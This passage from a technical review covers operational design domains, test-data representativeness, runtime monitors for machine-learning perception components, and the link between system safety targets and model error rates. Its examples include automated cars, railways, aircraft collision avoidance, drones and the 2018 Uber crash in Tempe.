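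This uncertainty carries over to the estimated risk. If the automated vehicle crashes in 10% of simulated close cut-ins, the estimate is 1.2 crashes per 1,000 hours, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 2.1. More simulations would make the 10% figure more precise, but not the count of 12 close cut-ins.

Engineers also need to know how the parameters vary within a scenario. They can fit a distribution to the recorded speeds and gaps, but it has to be a joint distribution. If drivers leave larger gaps at higher speeds, sampling speed and gap separately would produce too many cut-ins that combine high speed with a tiny gap, and engineers would overestimate the danger.

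Testers can run rare scenarios more often than they occur in operation if they weight the results to correct for it. In this example, only 0.3% of cut-ins are close ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three. Testers can instead run 500 close and 500 ordinary cut-ins, then weight the results by 0.3% and 99.7%. This resolves a conflict between completeness and representativeness, because the tests can include many examples of a rare condition without giving it too much influence on the average.

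Weighting cannot correct for data recorded in the wrong place or from the wrong kind of driver. Most traffic data describe people driving among other people. If an automated vehicle leaves a longer gap than a person would, other drivers may cut in more often, in which case the recorded frequency of cut-ins will be too low.

### Adding probabilities to a list of conditions

In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a way to add frequencies to the ODD itself. He starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and how they relate. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, such as "regional line, sharp left-hand curve, snow". He then assigns each class a probability and calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON.

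There are too many classes for anyone to enter a probability for each by hand, so engineers enter the distribution of each property separately and describe the dependencies between properties in simple terms. For a railway, they might state that faster lines tend to be straighter, or that snow requires cold weather. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

The dependencies matter because the separate distributions do not determine the combinations. Suppose half of all lines are urban and half are high-speed, and half of all track sections are curved and half straight:

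| Combination | No dependency | Strongest possible dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, curved | 25% | 50% |
| Urban, straight | 25% | 0% |
| High-speed, curved | 25% | 0% |
| High-speed, straight | 25% | 50% |

Both columns agree perfectly with the separate distributions. Stefani and colleagues check one parameter at a time, so their method would give a data set with either pattern a perfect score on both properties. A separate check covers whether each relevant combination occurs, but not how the combinations are distributed. A PEON includes that distribution, provided that the engineers have described the dependencies correctly.

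To create a test, a program first draws a class and then a value within it. For example, it might draw the class "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, and then a speed of 87 km/h. Ideally, engineers keep dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock admits this is hardly achievable in practice and recommends making the model as detailed as possible.

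Random sampling from the model also lets developers calculate how many tests are enough. Suppose a system may fail in at most 1% of cases and its developer expects a rate of 0.5%. To keep the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the system at 5% each, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 3,130 tests. For a limit of one failure in a million and an expected rate half as high, it requires about 32 million. That many tests are feasible only in simulation, and the calculated numbers are valid only if the PEON's probabilities are right.

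Developers can also use a PEON to check training data, by labelling a random sample and comparing its proportions with those in the PEON. If detailed labels would cost too much, they can merge classes first, for example by treating all shades of green as one colour.

Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models worked much better than choosing combinations without regard to frequency. The research project AI-LOK used a rudimentary PEON to produce tests for an obstacle detector on trains. The railway model in the 2026 paper is mainly a demonstration of how to build a PEON. It assumes uniform distributions for the movements of trains and cars, and does not account for drivers usually slowing down as they approach a level crossing. A developer would need to add this behavior to estimate the risk at crossings.

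A PEON shows that an ODD can include frequencies without being data-centric. Road engineers could attach probabilities to the taxonomy in ISO 34503 in much the same way, although a road has many more kinds of traffic than a railway line.

### When the true distribution is unknown

Both approaches depend on information that developers lack before a system enters service, because no one has yet recorded the system in operation. EASA's study lists getting reliable information about operating distributions as one of the main difficulties in judging representativeness, and it found no ready-made method for specifying these distributions before data collection.

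Existing operations can stand in for future ones, but this can make the check circular. If an airline takes both its target distribution and its test data from last year's flights, the divergence between them will be close to zero whether or not next year's flights are similar. It would be more useful to compare the test data with flights from a different year or a different airline.

Operating the system can also change the distribution. In the VerticalCAS simulations, the aircraft began to follow the software's advice about 30 seconds before the closest approach. From then on, its vertical speed depended largely on whether the software had advised a climb or a descent. A retrained network that gave different advice would produce different data, so developers cannot determine the final distribution of vertical speed before training.

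Developers can rely less on a single target by calculating results for several plausible ones. If night landings might account for 10% to 30% of operations, with clear days making up the difference, the runway detector's error rate lies between 2.2% and 4.0%. This range is more useful to an assessor than a single figure of 3.1%. A stricter developer could require an acceptable error rate under every condition, as Wiesbrock does for skin colour. The proportions would then no longer affect whether the system passes, but the detector would have to improve at night.

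Once the system is in service, the operator can count how often each condition occurs and recalculate the average without repeating the tests. This works only if the developers kept separate results for each condition and the error rates stay the same. If airports replace their runway lights, night images will look different and the old figure of 10% may no longer hold.

A change in proportions is easy to miss because every individual input can look normal. If night landings rise from 20% to 40% of flights, replacing landings on clear days, the detector's error rate rises from 3.1% to 4.9%, although each landing is still inside the ODD. Operators can detect this only by comparing many flights over time.

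## Conditions nobody listed, and detecting them in operation

An airline can count its night landings only if it records the time of each landing. Similarly, if engineers leave a relevant condition off their list of operating conditions, a system can fail while every recorded value is within its limits.

To find conditions missing from the ODD definition, road engineers search for unknown scenarios, and Kaakai and colleagues search for missing parameters. Neither search can find all of them, so engineers also use *runtime monitors*, which check during operation whether the system is still inside its ODD.

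### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) gives two reasons why a vehicle can be unsafe when nothing has broken. The developers may not have specified the right behaviour, for example because they never considered a lorry reversing on the hard shoulder. Or some part of the vehicle may not perform well enough, as when heavy spray hides a car from the camera. Engineers call the spray a *triggering condition* because it sets off a reaction that can lead to harm.

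The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that developers have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Ansys, which sells simulation software, says the priority is to discover unknown hazardous scenarios.

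Unknown hazardous scenarios and novelty data overlap only partly:

| Situation | ISO 21448 | Data category |
|---|---|---|
| Tests have shown that the system fails at a listed combination of conditions | Known hazardous | Nominal, edge or corner case |
| The system would fail at a listed combination that no one has tested | Unknown hazardous | Nominal, edge or corner case |
| The system would fail under an unlisted condition, which engineers would have excluded | Unknown hazardous | Novelty |
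| An unlisted condition makes no difference | Not hazardous | Nominal |

Road engineers are therefore looking for unsafe combinations of listed parameters as well as missing parameters. Most of the VerticalCAS networks, for instance, gave unsafe advice at permitted combinations. Adding a parameter to the ODD would not have exposed this, but testing more combinations could have.

Developers also have to estimate the remaining risk, which is difficult because it depends on how many hazards they have not yet found. Suppose testers meet one new hazard in 1,000 hours of driving. If the vehicle has a single hazard that occurs about once in 1,000 hours, fixing it solves the problem. But if the vehicle has 1,000 different hazards that each occur once in a million hours, testers would also meet about one in 1,000 hours, and fixing it would leave 999. Developers can distinguish these cases only by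 further driving.

New hazards also appear after testing. In a thesis on ISO 21448, Adee describes an automated vehicle's surroundings as an "open context" that changes continually. When electric scooters spread through cities, for example, they created scenarios that developers of older vehicles had no reason to list.

### The domain a neural network responds to

Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a longer list does not solve the underlying problem. A written operating range is a good guide for a physical part. A pump might work between −20 and 50 °C because engineers chose its materials for that range, and a thermometer can show when it gets too hot. A human operator also understands the conditions much as the designers do.

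A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the patterns that affect its output may not correspond to rain, dusk or any other condition a person would list. Ryan and McDermid conclude that developers who rely too heavily on a human description when they choose data and tests will gain false confidence. In their view, a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data would at best close a few more gaps.

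In one example, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD for city driving might list buildings, buses and daylight without mentioning murals. Engineers could add murals, but the detector might still mistake an advertisement or a reflection for a bus. This single photograph shows that an unlisted detail can change the output, but not how common such mistakes are.

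Better evidence comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, in which researchers added artificial fog and noise to images of runways. Their runway detector made errors on 20% of the original images, 29% of those with the heaviest fog, and 32% of those with the lightest noise. A pilot would probably find heavy fog harder than a slightly grainy picture. Engineers who listed only the conditions that trouble people could therefore test the detector thoroughly in fog and miss its sensitivity to noise.

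### Checking the Tempe example

Ryan and McDermid also cite a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. They say the system failed to recognise her, repeatedly changed how it classified her, lost information about her path and failed to warn the distracted safety driver.

The findings of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, support most of this account:

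- The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then at various times as an unknown object and a bicyclist.
- After each change of classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.
- It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when its permitted braking could no longer prevent one.

The last part of the account needs a small correction, because the system did warn the driver. According to *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the alert came one second after that 1.2-second mark. That left the driver about 0.2 seconds, far too little to react.

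The vehicle could have stopped if it had responded earlier. It was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 m away when it detected her. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly braking could build up. Even within these limits, it could have stopped in about 41 m, the distance it covered in about two seconds at 44 mph.

Several of the causes were rules engineers had written. One made the software discard an object's history when its classification changed. Another assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so the software could not predict that one would cross until it had continually detected and classified the person as a pedestrian. A third suppressed braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid unnecessary manoeuvres after false alarms. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the driver, who was streaming a television show,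 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A scenario test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road could have uncovered the rule about discarding an object's history, because it would have exercised the whole vehicle. Querying a neural network would not have uncovered it. Among many other changes, Uber later modified the software to keep the history. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

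The crash is still a good example of why meeting an ODD's conditions is weak evidence of safety. Uber allowed testing on urban roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather, and the software could start only on mapped routes. The vehicle was on a mapped route and the road was dry, so a monitor checking these conditions would have detected no violation.

The Uber crash is less convincing as an example of an unknown hazard. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk" from its system's limitations. There were four signs near the crash site against crossing there, so someone had already foreseen that pedestrians might. In ISO 21448's terms, this was closer to a known hazardous scenario that the developers had handled badly.

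### Asking the model where it fails

Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description. Engineers would use it to design and train the model, then "interrogate" the model to find out where it actually works. The gaps between the described domain and the one where the model works would show which safeguards the system needs and what its monitors should detect.

Ryan and McDermid would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and no other safeguard would deal with it more effectively. Retraining can open new gaps while closing one, and engineers would then have to repeat the safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid do not give a method for the interrogation and say they are unsure how feasible it is. Translating the numbers inside a model into conditions that safety engineers can use is a substantial challenge.

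*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn a monitor from counterexamples without examining the model's internal workings. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the domain in which the model is safe to use.

Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) tested a detector of other aircraft in a flight simulator. Their simplified ODD covered aircraft up to 100 ft above or below, with a combined speed of up to 500 knots:

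| | Inside the stated ODD | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | 100 ft | 200 ft |
| Combined speed | About 400 knots | About 400 knots |
| Moments with a correct detection | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The five failures are more informative than the three successes inside the ODD, which Lukić and colleagues took as support for its limits. Altitude and speed hardly changed during each run, but the detector found the aircraft on only part of its path, so the missing parameter is probably distance or viewing angle. The sixteen observations show that this ODD is incomplete, although they are far too few to define one.

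In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used decision trees to learn new ODD limits from simulations of a system that parks a car without a driver. A decision tree divides data with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 44 km/h, producing rules that people can read.

Readable rules can still be hard to interpret. In their example, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h. Another, with the same limits on light, visibility and sun angle, permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is no more than 1.84 cm/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather can therefore be excluded by the first rule and permitted by the second. The first rule was probably meant to apply only up to 56.64 km/h, but the ODD would then exclude 50 km/h and permit 60 km/h. This pattern might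 be a real peculiarity of the system or a result of too few simulations, and the rules alone do not show which.

*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a more complete set of tools, still in development at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Engineers write an ODD in the OpenODD format and use it to generate simulated scenarios inside the domain and at its edges. The simulator can vary rain, snow, fog and daylight. Engineers can then refine the limits and use the same description for a runtime monitor.

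These methods all vary conditions that someone has already named. They can correct the limit on a named condition, and unexplained failures can hint at a missing parameter, as in the aircraft example. But if a detector mistakes murals for buses, tests in a simulator that has no murals will not reveal the error.

### A flight trial with listed conditions

Torens, Jünger and colleagues at DLR tested monitoring in flight in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025). They used a six-rotor drone to represent an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site. They used a neural network to look for people in images from a downward-facing camera, with mannequins in place of people for safety.

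They set separate limits for the aircraft and the network:

| Condition | Aircraft (OD) | Network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

The ODD also included *geofences*, virtual boundaries around the areas where the drone could fly. These kept roads, trees and houses out of the images, since an unfamiliar background could cause the network to make errors.

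The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587, in which mannequins appeared 684 times. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins the network found.

| | All flights | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |

This large improvement counts against the strongest reading of Ryan and McDermid's position. The team chose the limits using the training data and engineering judgement, and these human descriptions captured much of what affected the network.

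The trial does not show that the limits are in the right place. Flights outside the ODD were mostly well outside it, for example at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. The results would have been the same even if the network worked just as well at 60 m as at 50 m. Torens and colleagues also do not report what share of images the ODD limits excluded, so it is unclear how much the limits reduce availability.

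Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. The system could process up to 15 images per second, so it might find a missed person in the next image. More images would not help if the cause of the miss persisted, such as clothing that matched the ground.

### Can a monitor detect novelty data?

Kaakai and colleagues argue that novelty data may be undetectable in operation. If a monitor could detect them, engineers would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD, and the data would no longer be novelty data.

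The argument is sound for a monitor that reads only the listed parameters, because novelty data have permitted values for all of them. A monitor based on the affinity score of Christensen and colleagues is one such monitor.

But as a general claim, the argument assumes that engineers have already identified everything their equipment could detect. A detector that compares new images with the training images can flag a new image as unusual even if no one has named the cause.

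The last flight of the German trial tested something similar. Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to imitate a faulty sensor. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle. The team also measured four properties of each image:

- brightness
- saturation, or how strong the colours are
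- entropy, which is low when an image has little contrast
- the amount of edges

The first three were similar with and without the tape. The edge score was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly.

Kaakai and colleagues could reply that blur was on their list of possible parameters. If the ODD had included a limit on blur, the taped images would have been outliers and not novelty data. The objection is fair because Torens and colleagues had asked experts which image properties to measure. But no one had to list tape itself, and the same measure might also respond to condensation or a scratched lens. Engineers could look for the cause after the alarm.

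Once they had found the lens contamination, they could add a limit on it to the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues' argument would then be correct in hindsight, although the monitor had detected the condition before anyone listed it.

Some omitted conditions do not appear in a model's inputs. For example, a take-off model that receives only speed and altitude has no input showing that the day is hot. A thermometer would measure the heat, but an engineer would install one only after recognising that temperature matters. The 2023 argument holds for this kind of novelty data.

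### Three monitors on the same runway images

A monitor that detects unusual conditions is useful only if it does not reject too many good results. In the runway experiment, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the researchers had used in training.

The *ODD monitor* checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the six limits in Cappi and colleagues' ODD. The *out-of-distribution monitor* checked the same four image properties as in the German trial, and rejected an image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.

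The *model-scope monitor* checked numbers that the detector computed just before its output. The researchers had collected these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and drawn a multidimensional box around each group. In operation, numbers outside every box were a sign that the detection might be wrong.

An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The percentages below follow from the published results:

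| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than rejecting images at random, which would have left the error rate at 20.2%. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with fewer than half as many false alarms. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but mainly because they rejected 41% of all images.

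An ODD monitor can be right to reject an image that the detector would have processed correctly, because no one has shown that the detector is reliable outside the ODD. Even so, the human-defined position limits in this experiment barely separated the detector's errors from its successes, unlike the limits in the German trial. This may be because the runway limits describe a normal landing, whereas the German team chose limits that suited their training data.

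The researchers then distorted the images without changing the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor could not respond to the distortion. These are some of the results for the out-of-distribution monitor:

| Distortion | Detector's error rate | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heaviest fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
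| Lightest noise | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

The monitor flagged almost every noisy image without any rule about noise, which again shows that a condition can be detected without being listed. But it could not identify which of those images the detector would still process correctly. In the lightest fog, it rejected a slightly larger share of the correct results than of the errors.

The researchers accept frequent rejection because such distortions are rare. This is reasonable for a faulty camera, which needs repair anyway, but less convincing for light fog, which is common at many airports.

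The model-scope monitor had the opposite weakness. It performed best on ordinary images but caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. Distortion can affect the internal numbers this monitor depends on, so the researchers recommend filtering out unusual images first. They conclude that all the monitors still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### What each monitor can be verified against

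A monitor that checks named conditions is the easiest to verify because each rule has a correct answer. For a limit of 10 m/s, a tester can enter 9.9 and 10.1 and check that only 10.1 raises an alarm. The German team wrote its limits on altitude, speed and camera angle in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* examines RTLola in light of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

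Such monitors have also flown on larger aircraft. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe integrating one into electric aircraft made by Volocopter and using it in test flights. Because the aircraft's hardware and software changed often, they put the monitor's connections to the aircraft in a separate layer. They could adapt this layer without changing the monitor's core, which a program had generated from the written rules.

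A monitor with correct rules can still fail if its measurements are wrong or missing. The German drone's navigation system gave altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth, so the team had to subtract the terrain height using a map. If the map omitted a 15 m building, the monitor could report 30 m when the drone was only 15 m above the roof. In the runway experiment, the ODD required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the images had no weather records. Uber's software checked the vehicle's location but relied on the drivers to check the weather.

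An out-of-distribution monitor has no comparable rule, since no document defines every way an image can be unusual. Testers can measure false alarms on ordinary images kept out of training. To measure missed cases, they have to choose examples of unusual images, and the choice largely determines the result. In the runway experiment, the share of errors caught ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the distortion. Good results on blur and noise would be weak evidence that the monitor can detect snow or a flock of birds.

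Testers can verify a model-scope monitor against the detector's actual errors, which are more relevant to safety than whether an image is unusual. But they need correct labels for every test image. The monitor is also specific to one version of the model, so they have to rebuild and retest it after the model is retrained.

EASA asks developers to design the system to check that inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution, and that outputs stay within their performance limits. Developers must also specify how the constituent will detect out-of-distribution inputs.

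A person or an automatic system then has to respond to an alarm. In the design by Torens and colleagues, the software treats the network's results as trustworthy only if both the ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor accept the input. Otherwise, a warning light comes on, and the pilot can look at the image and decide whether to abort the landing. The prototype was not connected to the autopilot, so the trial did not test an automatic response.

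If the response is automatic, the software of an aircraft flying close to an altitude limit might switch repeatedly between the network and a backup. Earlier warnings and a gradual reduction in function can make the change less abrupt. If the network must stay off after the first alarm, even a brief false alarm will disable it for the rest of the flight.

Flight recordings can help engineers find what caused an alarm, and EASA requires systems to store the data needed to explain their behaviour afterwards. To find conditions that the monitors missed, engineers also need to examine failures that raised no alarm. In the runway experiment, about half of the detector's errors raised no alarm, even with all three monitors running.

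## Linking operating scenarios to data requirements

To use tests of a component as evidence about the whole system, engineers need to know which of the component's errors can lead to harm. Many errors by a runway detector, for example, are harmless because the detector finds the runway in the next image. A monitor that caught every error would not show how many of them endanger an aircraft.

### What single data points leave out

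*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard measures such as recall treat all errors equally. Missing a pedestrian 5 m ahead lowers recall as much as missing one 80 m away. *EPSM* (2025) warns that detectors with high precision and recall can therefore still make errors that could cause severe accidents.

The order of the errors matters too. In both simulator runs by Lukić and colleagues, the detector found the other aircraft at three consecutive moments and then lost it. Three scattered detections would give the same score, but they would not trigger a warning to the pilot in a system that requires three in a row.

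Single data points also leave out feedback and other road users' reactions, because a fixed set of images stays the same whatever the car does.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for planners, the software that chooses a car's path. In an *open-loop* test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded situation, which does not change in response. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulated car follows the path and the traffic reacts.

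For seven planners, the distance between the proposed path and the one a human driver took hardly predicted the closed-loop score. The rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.14, weaker than the −0.36 that Wang and colleagues report. A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions and progress over four seconds, had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners.

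Even with the newer score, the planner SafeDrive came third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed-loop test, despite having the best open-loop collision score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. But they also say that slow driving is reported separately in the closed-loop scores they used, so the cause is unclear.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a more general reason for such disagreements. Open-loop tests use situations that an expert driver reached, rather than those a car's own earlier decisions would lead to in operation.

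### What whole-system scenarios leave out

A scenario test can show that a car crashed without showing why. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that turns left in front of an oncoming vehicle. The car's detector may have missed the vehicle or misjudged its position or speed, or the planner may have made a mistake even though the detector was right.

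A successful test can also hide errors, as when a car's radar makes up for a mistake by its camera. If testers record only the result, they will not learn how close the car came to failing.

Salay and colleagues found that safety cases seldom connect the two levels. One earlier template included a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them, but it did not explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

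### From a safety target to an error rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a way to calculate the connection. Pai, who also co-wrote the 2023 proposal on data categories, uses the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed to aircraft. A neural network looks for "no entry" signs in camera images. Other software then examines 12 results at a time and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections.

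The calculation starts with the severity of a missing warning, which counts as a minor failure because pilots also watch for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to divide this allowance among the components. The learned component is allowed a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability per flight of failing to confirm a sign. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the component may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

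If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, the probability of failing to confirm it is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from y to n

Here n is the number of images, y is the number of misses that prevents confirmation, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from n. Pai requires six detections in 12 images, so seven misses prevent confirmation.

| Miss rate per image | Missed signs per 10,000 |
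|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2 (the target) |
| 20% | 39 |

Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing, which is equivalent to a recall of at least 90%. An earlier assessment of the same system used five detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 19%. By Pai's formula, the system would then miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the target.

Developers also need enough test images to measure the miss rate accurately. To keep the measured rate within ε of the true one, except with probability δ, they need

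η ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

independent images. Pai sets ε to 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001. This gives 26,393 images.

One of the derived requirements is too strict. Pai limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 18.7%, which permits two misses but not three. A detector with the required miss rate of 10% would exceed this limit in about 11% of sets, even though it would still confirm almost every sign.

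### When errors occur together

Pai's formula assumes that the errors are independent. But the 12 images show the same sign a fraction of a second apart, so glare or dirt can obscure it in all of them. Suppose a detector misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the other nine every time. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but it fails to confirm 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that the requirements remain valid because random errors lie between perfect performance and constant failure. The example shows that the limit on misses per image alone cannot guarantee the target.

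However, Pai also requires developers to test the whole component on realistic sequences, which would expose the fault. This test is demanding because showing with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches, each in effect a short scenario, with no missed signs.

Pai describes the method as initial and did not test a trained detector. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which become more common if the system needs fewer detections to confirm a sign.

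Salay and colleagues avoid the assumption of independence by defining *patterns* of errors. A pattern might be missing a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30% of the images. In simplified form, they limit the probability of a crash caused by such errors to

Σ P(scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(crash | pattern and scenario)

where the vertical bar means "given". For the left turn, engineers could estimate how often the scenario occurs from traffic records, how often the pattern occurs from tests of the detector, and how often it leads to a crash from simulations. The result is valid only if the engineers have found all the hazardous patterns and the rest of the car works as designed.

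Engineers also need to know where in the ODD the errors occur. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested an object detector on a set of 10,000 road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
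| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. Because the fog data include only 22 people, the true recall in fog could plausibly be from 10% to 44%, so Herd and colleagues also record how uncertain each estimate is. They propose using the performance estimates for a detector as assumptions about a planner's inputs, but they tested only one component and left combining components to future work.

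### Translating the aircraft's conditions into model inputs

The methods above work down from a harm to an error rate, whereas Werner and colleagues start with the operating conditions of an aircraft system and work down to the inputs of its ML constituents. They applied their framework to PYCASX, which contains VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart.

For each condition in the system's OD, they ask whether it matters to the constituent's task, then express it in the form the constituent receives. They also add properties of the sensors and any other factors that could affect learning. This reduced 37 entries for the system to 16 for the vertical constituent. Some of the changes were:

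| System | Vertical constituent |
|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft, 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference in altitude, −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Latitude and longitude | Omitted |
| Flight rules | Kept, because they affect how aircraft behave |
| Satellite positioning available | No positioning error |
| Pilot on board or remote | Reaction time of 0 s |

The limit on the difference in altitude follows from the other limits. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 ft/min, and the system looks up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft moving towards each other can therefore close at most 10,000 ft.

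A translation can lose something important, as the reaction time shows. Taken literally, an ODD that permits only a reaction time of zero excludes every human pilot. Werner and colleagues adopted this value from earlier research, but Julian and Kochenderfer found that delayed reactions can make the networks keep reversing their advice.

Werner and colleagues also entered distributions only for the seven attributes that never vary, leaving the other nine blank until data are available. They criticise an ODD from EASA's MLEAP project for having no distributions, but their own ODD is not yet much better in this respect.

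Their table format cannot express changes over time or limits that depend on several parameters. If visual and instrument flights had different speed limits, for example, the table could give only the combined range.

The case study shows that engineers can trace a constituent's parameters back to the system. Werner and colleagues judged that they had fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements in their results table and partly met the other three. They did not use the new ODD to collect data or train a model, so the study does not show whether the framework improves a model.

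### Generating scenarios from the ODD

Engineers can also use an ODD to produce tests of the whole system. In *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2024) created 1,800 encounters in which two aircraft would come dangerously close. They ran these encounters automatically in the FlightGear simulator, recorded the collision-avoidance system's advice and checked it against requirements.

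This shows that a program can turn an ODD into many working tests. Those tests may still miss important parts of the ODD, as in later VerticalCAS simulations, which had low coverage.

Test results can also lead engineers to change the ODD. After their second run, Lukić and colleagues raised the permitted altitude difference from 100 to 200 ft, although the detector had missed the aircraft at five of the eight moments. They describe their system as a minimal working example. A usable version would need a rule for deciding when a result justifies extending the ODD.

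### Tracing data to scenarios and back

Rabe proposes linking scenarios directly to data. Each scenario combines the possible positions, speeds and paths of the vehicle and other road users with conditions such as light and road type. Logical rules remove impossible combinations, and a *support function* then gives the set of data points that match each scenario.

Developers can use these sets to check three properties:

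- The data set is complete if every scenario has at least one data point.
- Its support is sufficient if every scenario has a chosen minimum number.
- Its distribution is suitable if the data represent the ODD without bias.

Linking scenarios to data lets developers find which scenarios an image belongs to when a detector fails on it. It also lets them check whether they have data for a scenario they add to the ODD.

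The link between scenarios and data is reliable only if the data are matched to the right scenario. A single photograph of a person at the edge of a road does not show whether the person is stepping onto it or leaving it. Developers would need a sequence of images or a record of the person's movement to tell which scenario applies.

Rabe also proposes removing data that the ODD does not require. The paper's abstract describes a substantial reduction in data with no loss of performance, but Rabe leaves the experiments that would measure this, using the KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes driving data sets, to future work. Removing data from just outside the ODD could also make a model less reliable near the ODD's limits.

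### An invented example: a shuttle that brakes for pedestrians

The shuttle in this example and all its figures are invented. It carries passengers around a campus at up to 18 km/h (5 m/s). A camera takes ten images per second, and a learned detector looks for people in them. Ordinary software applies the brakes once the detector has found a person in three of the last six images. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a similar system, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller.

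A road engineer might begin with the operating conditions:

| Condition | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Route | Paved campus paths shared with pedestrians |
| Light | At least 50 lux, which includes part of dusk |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h |
| Snow | None |
| Shuttle's speed | Up to 18 km/h |

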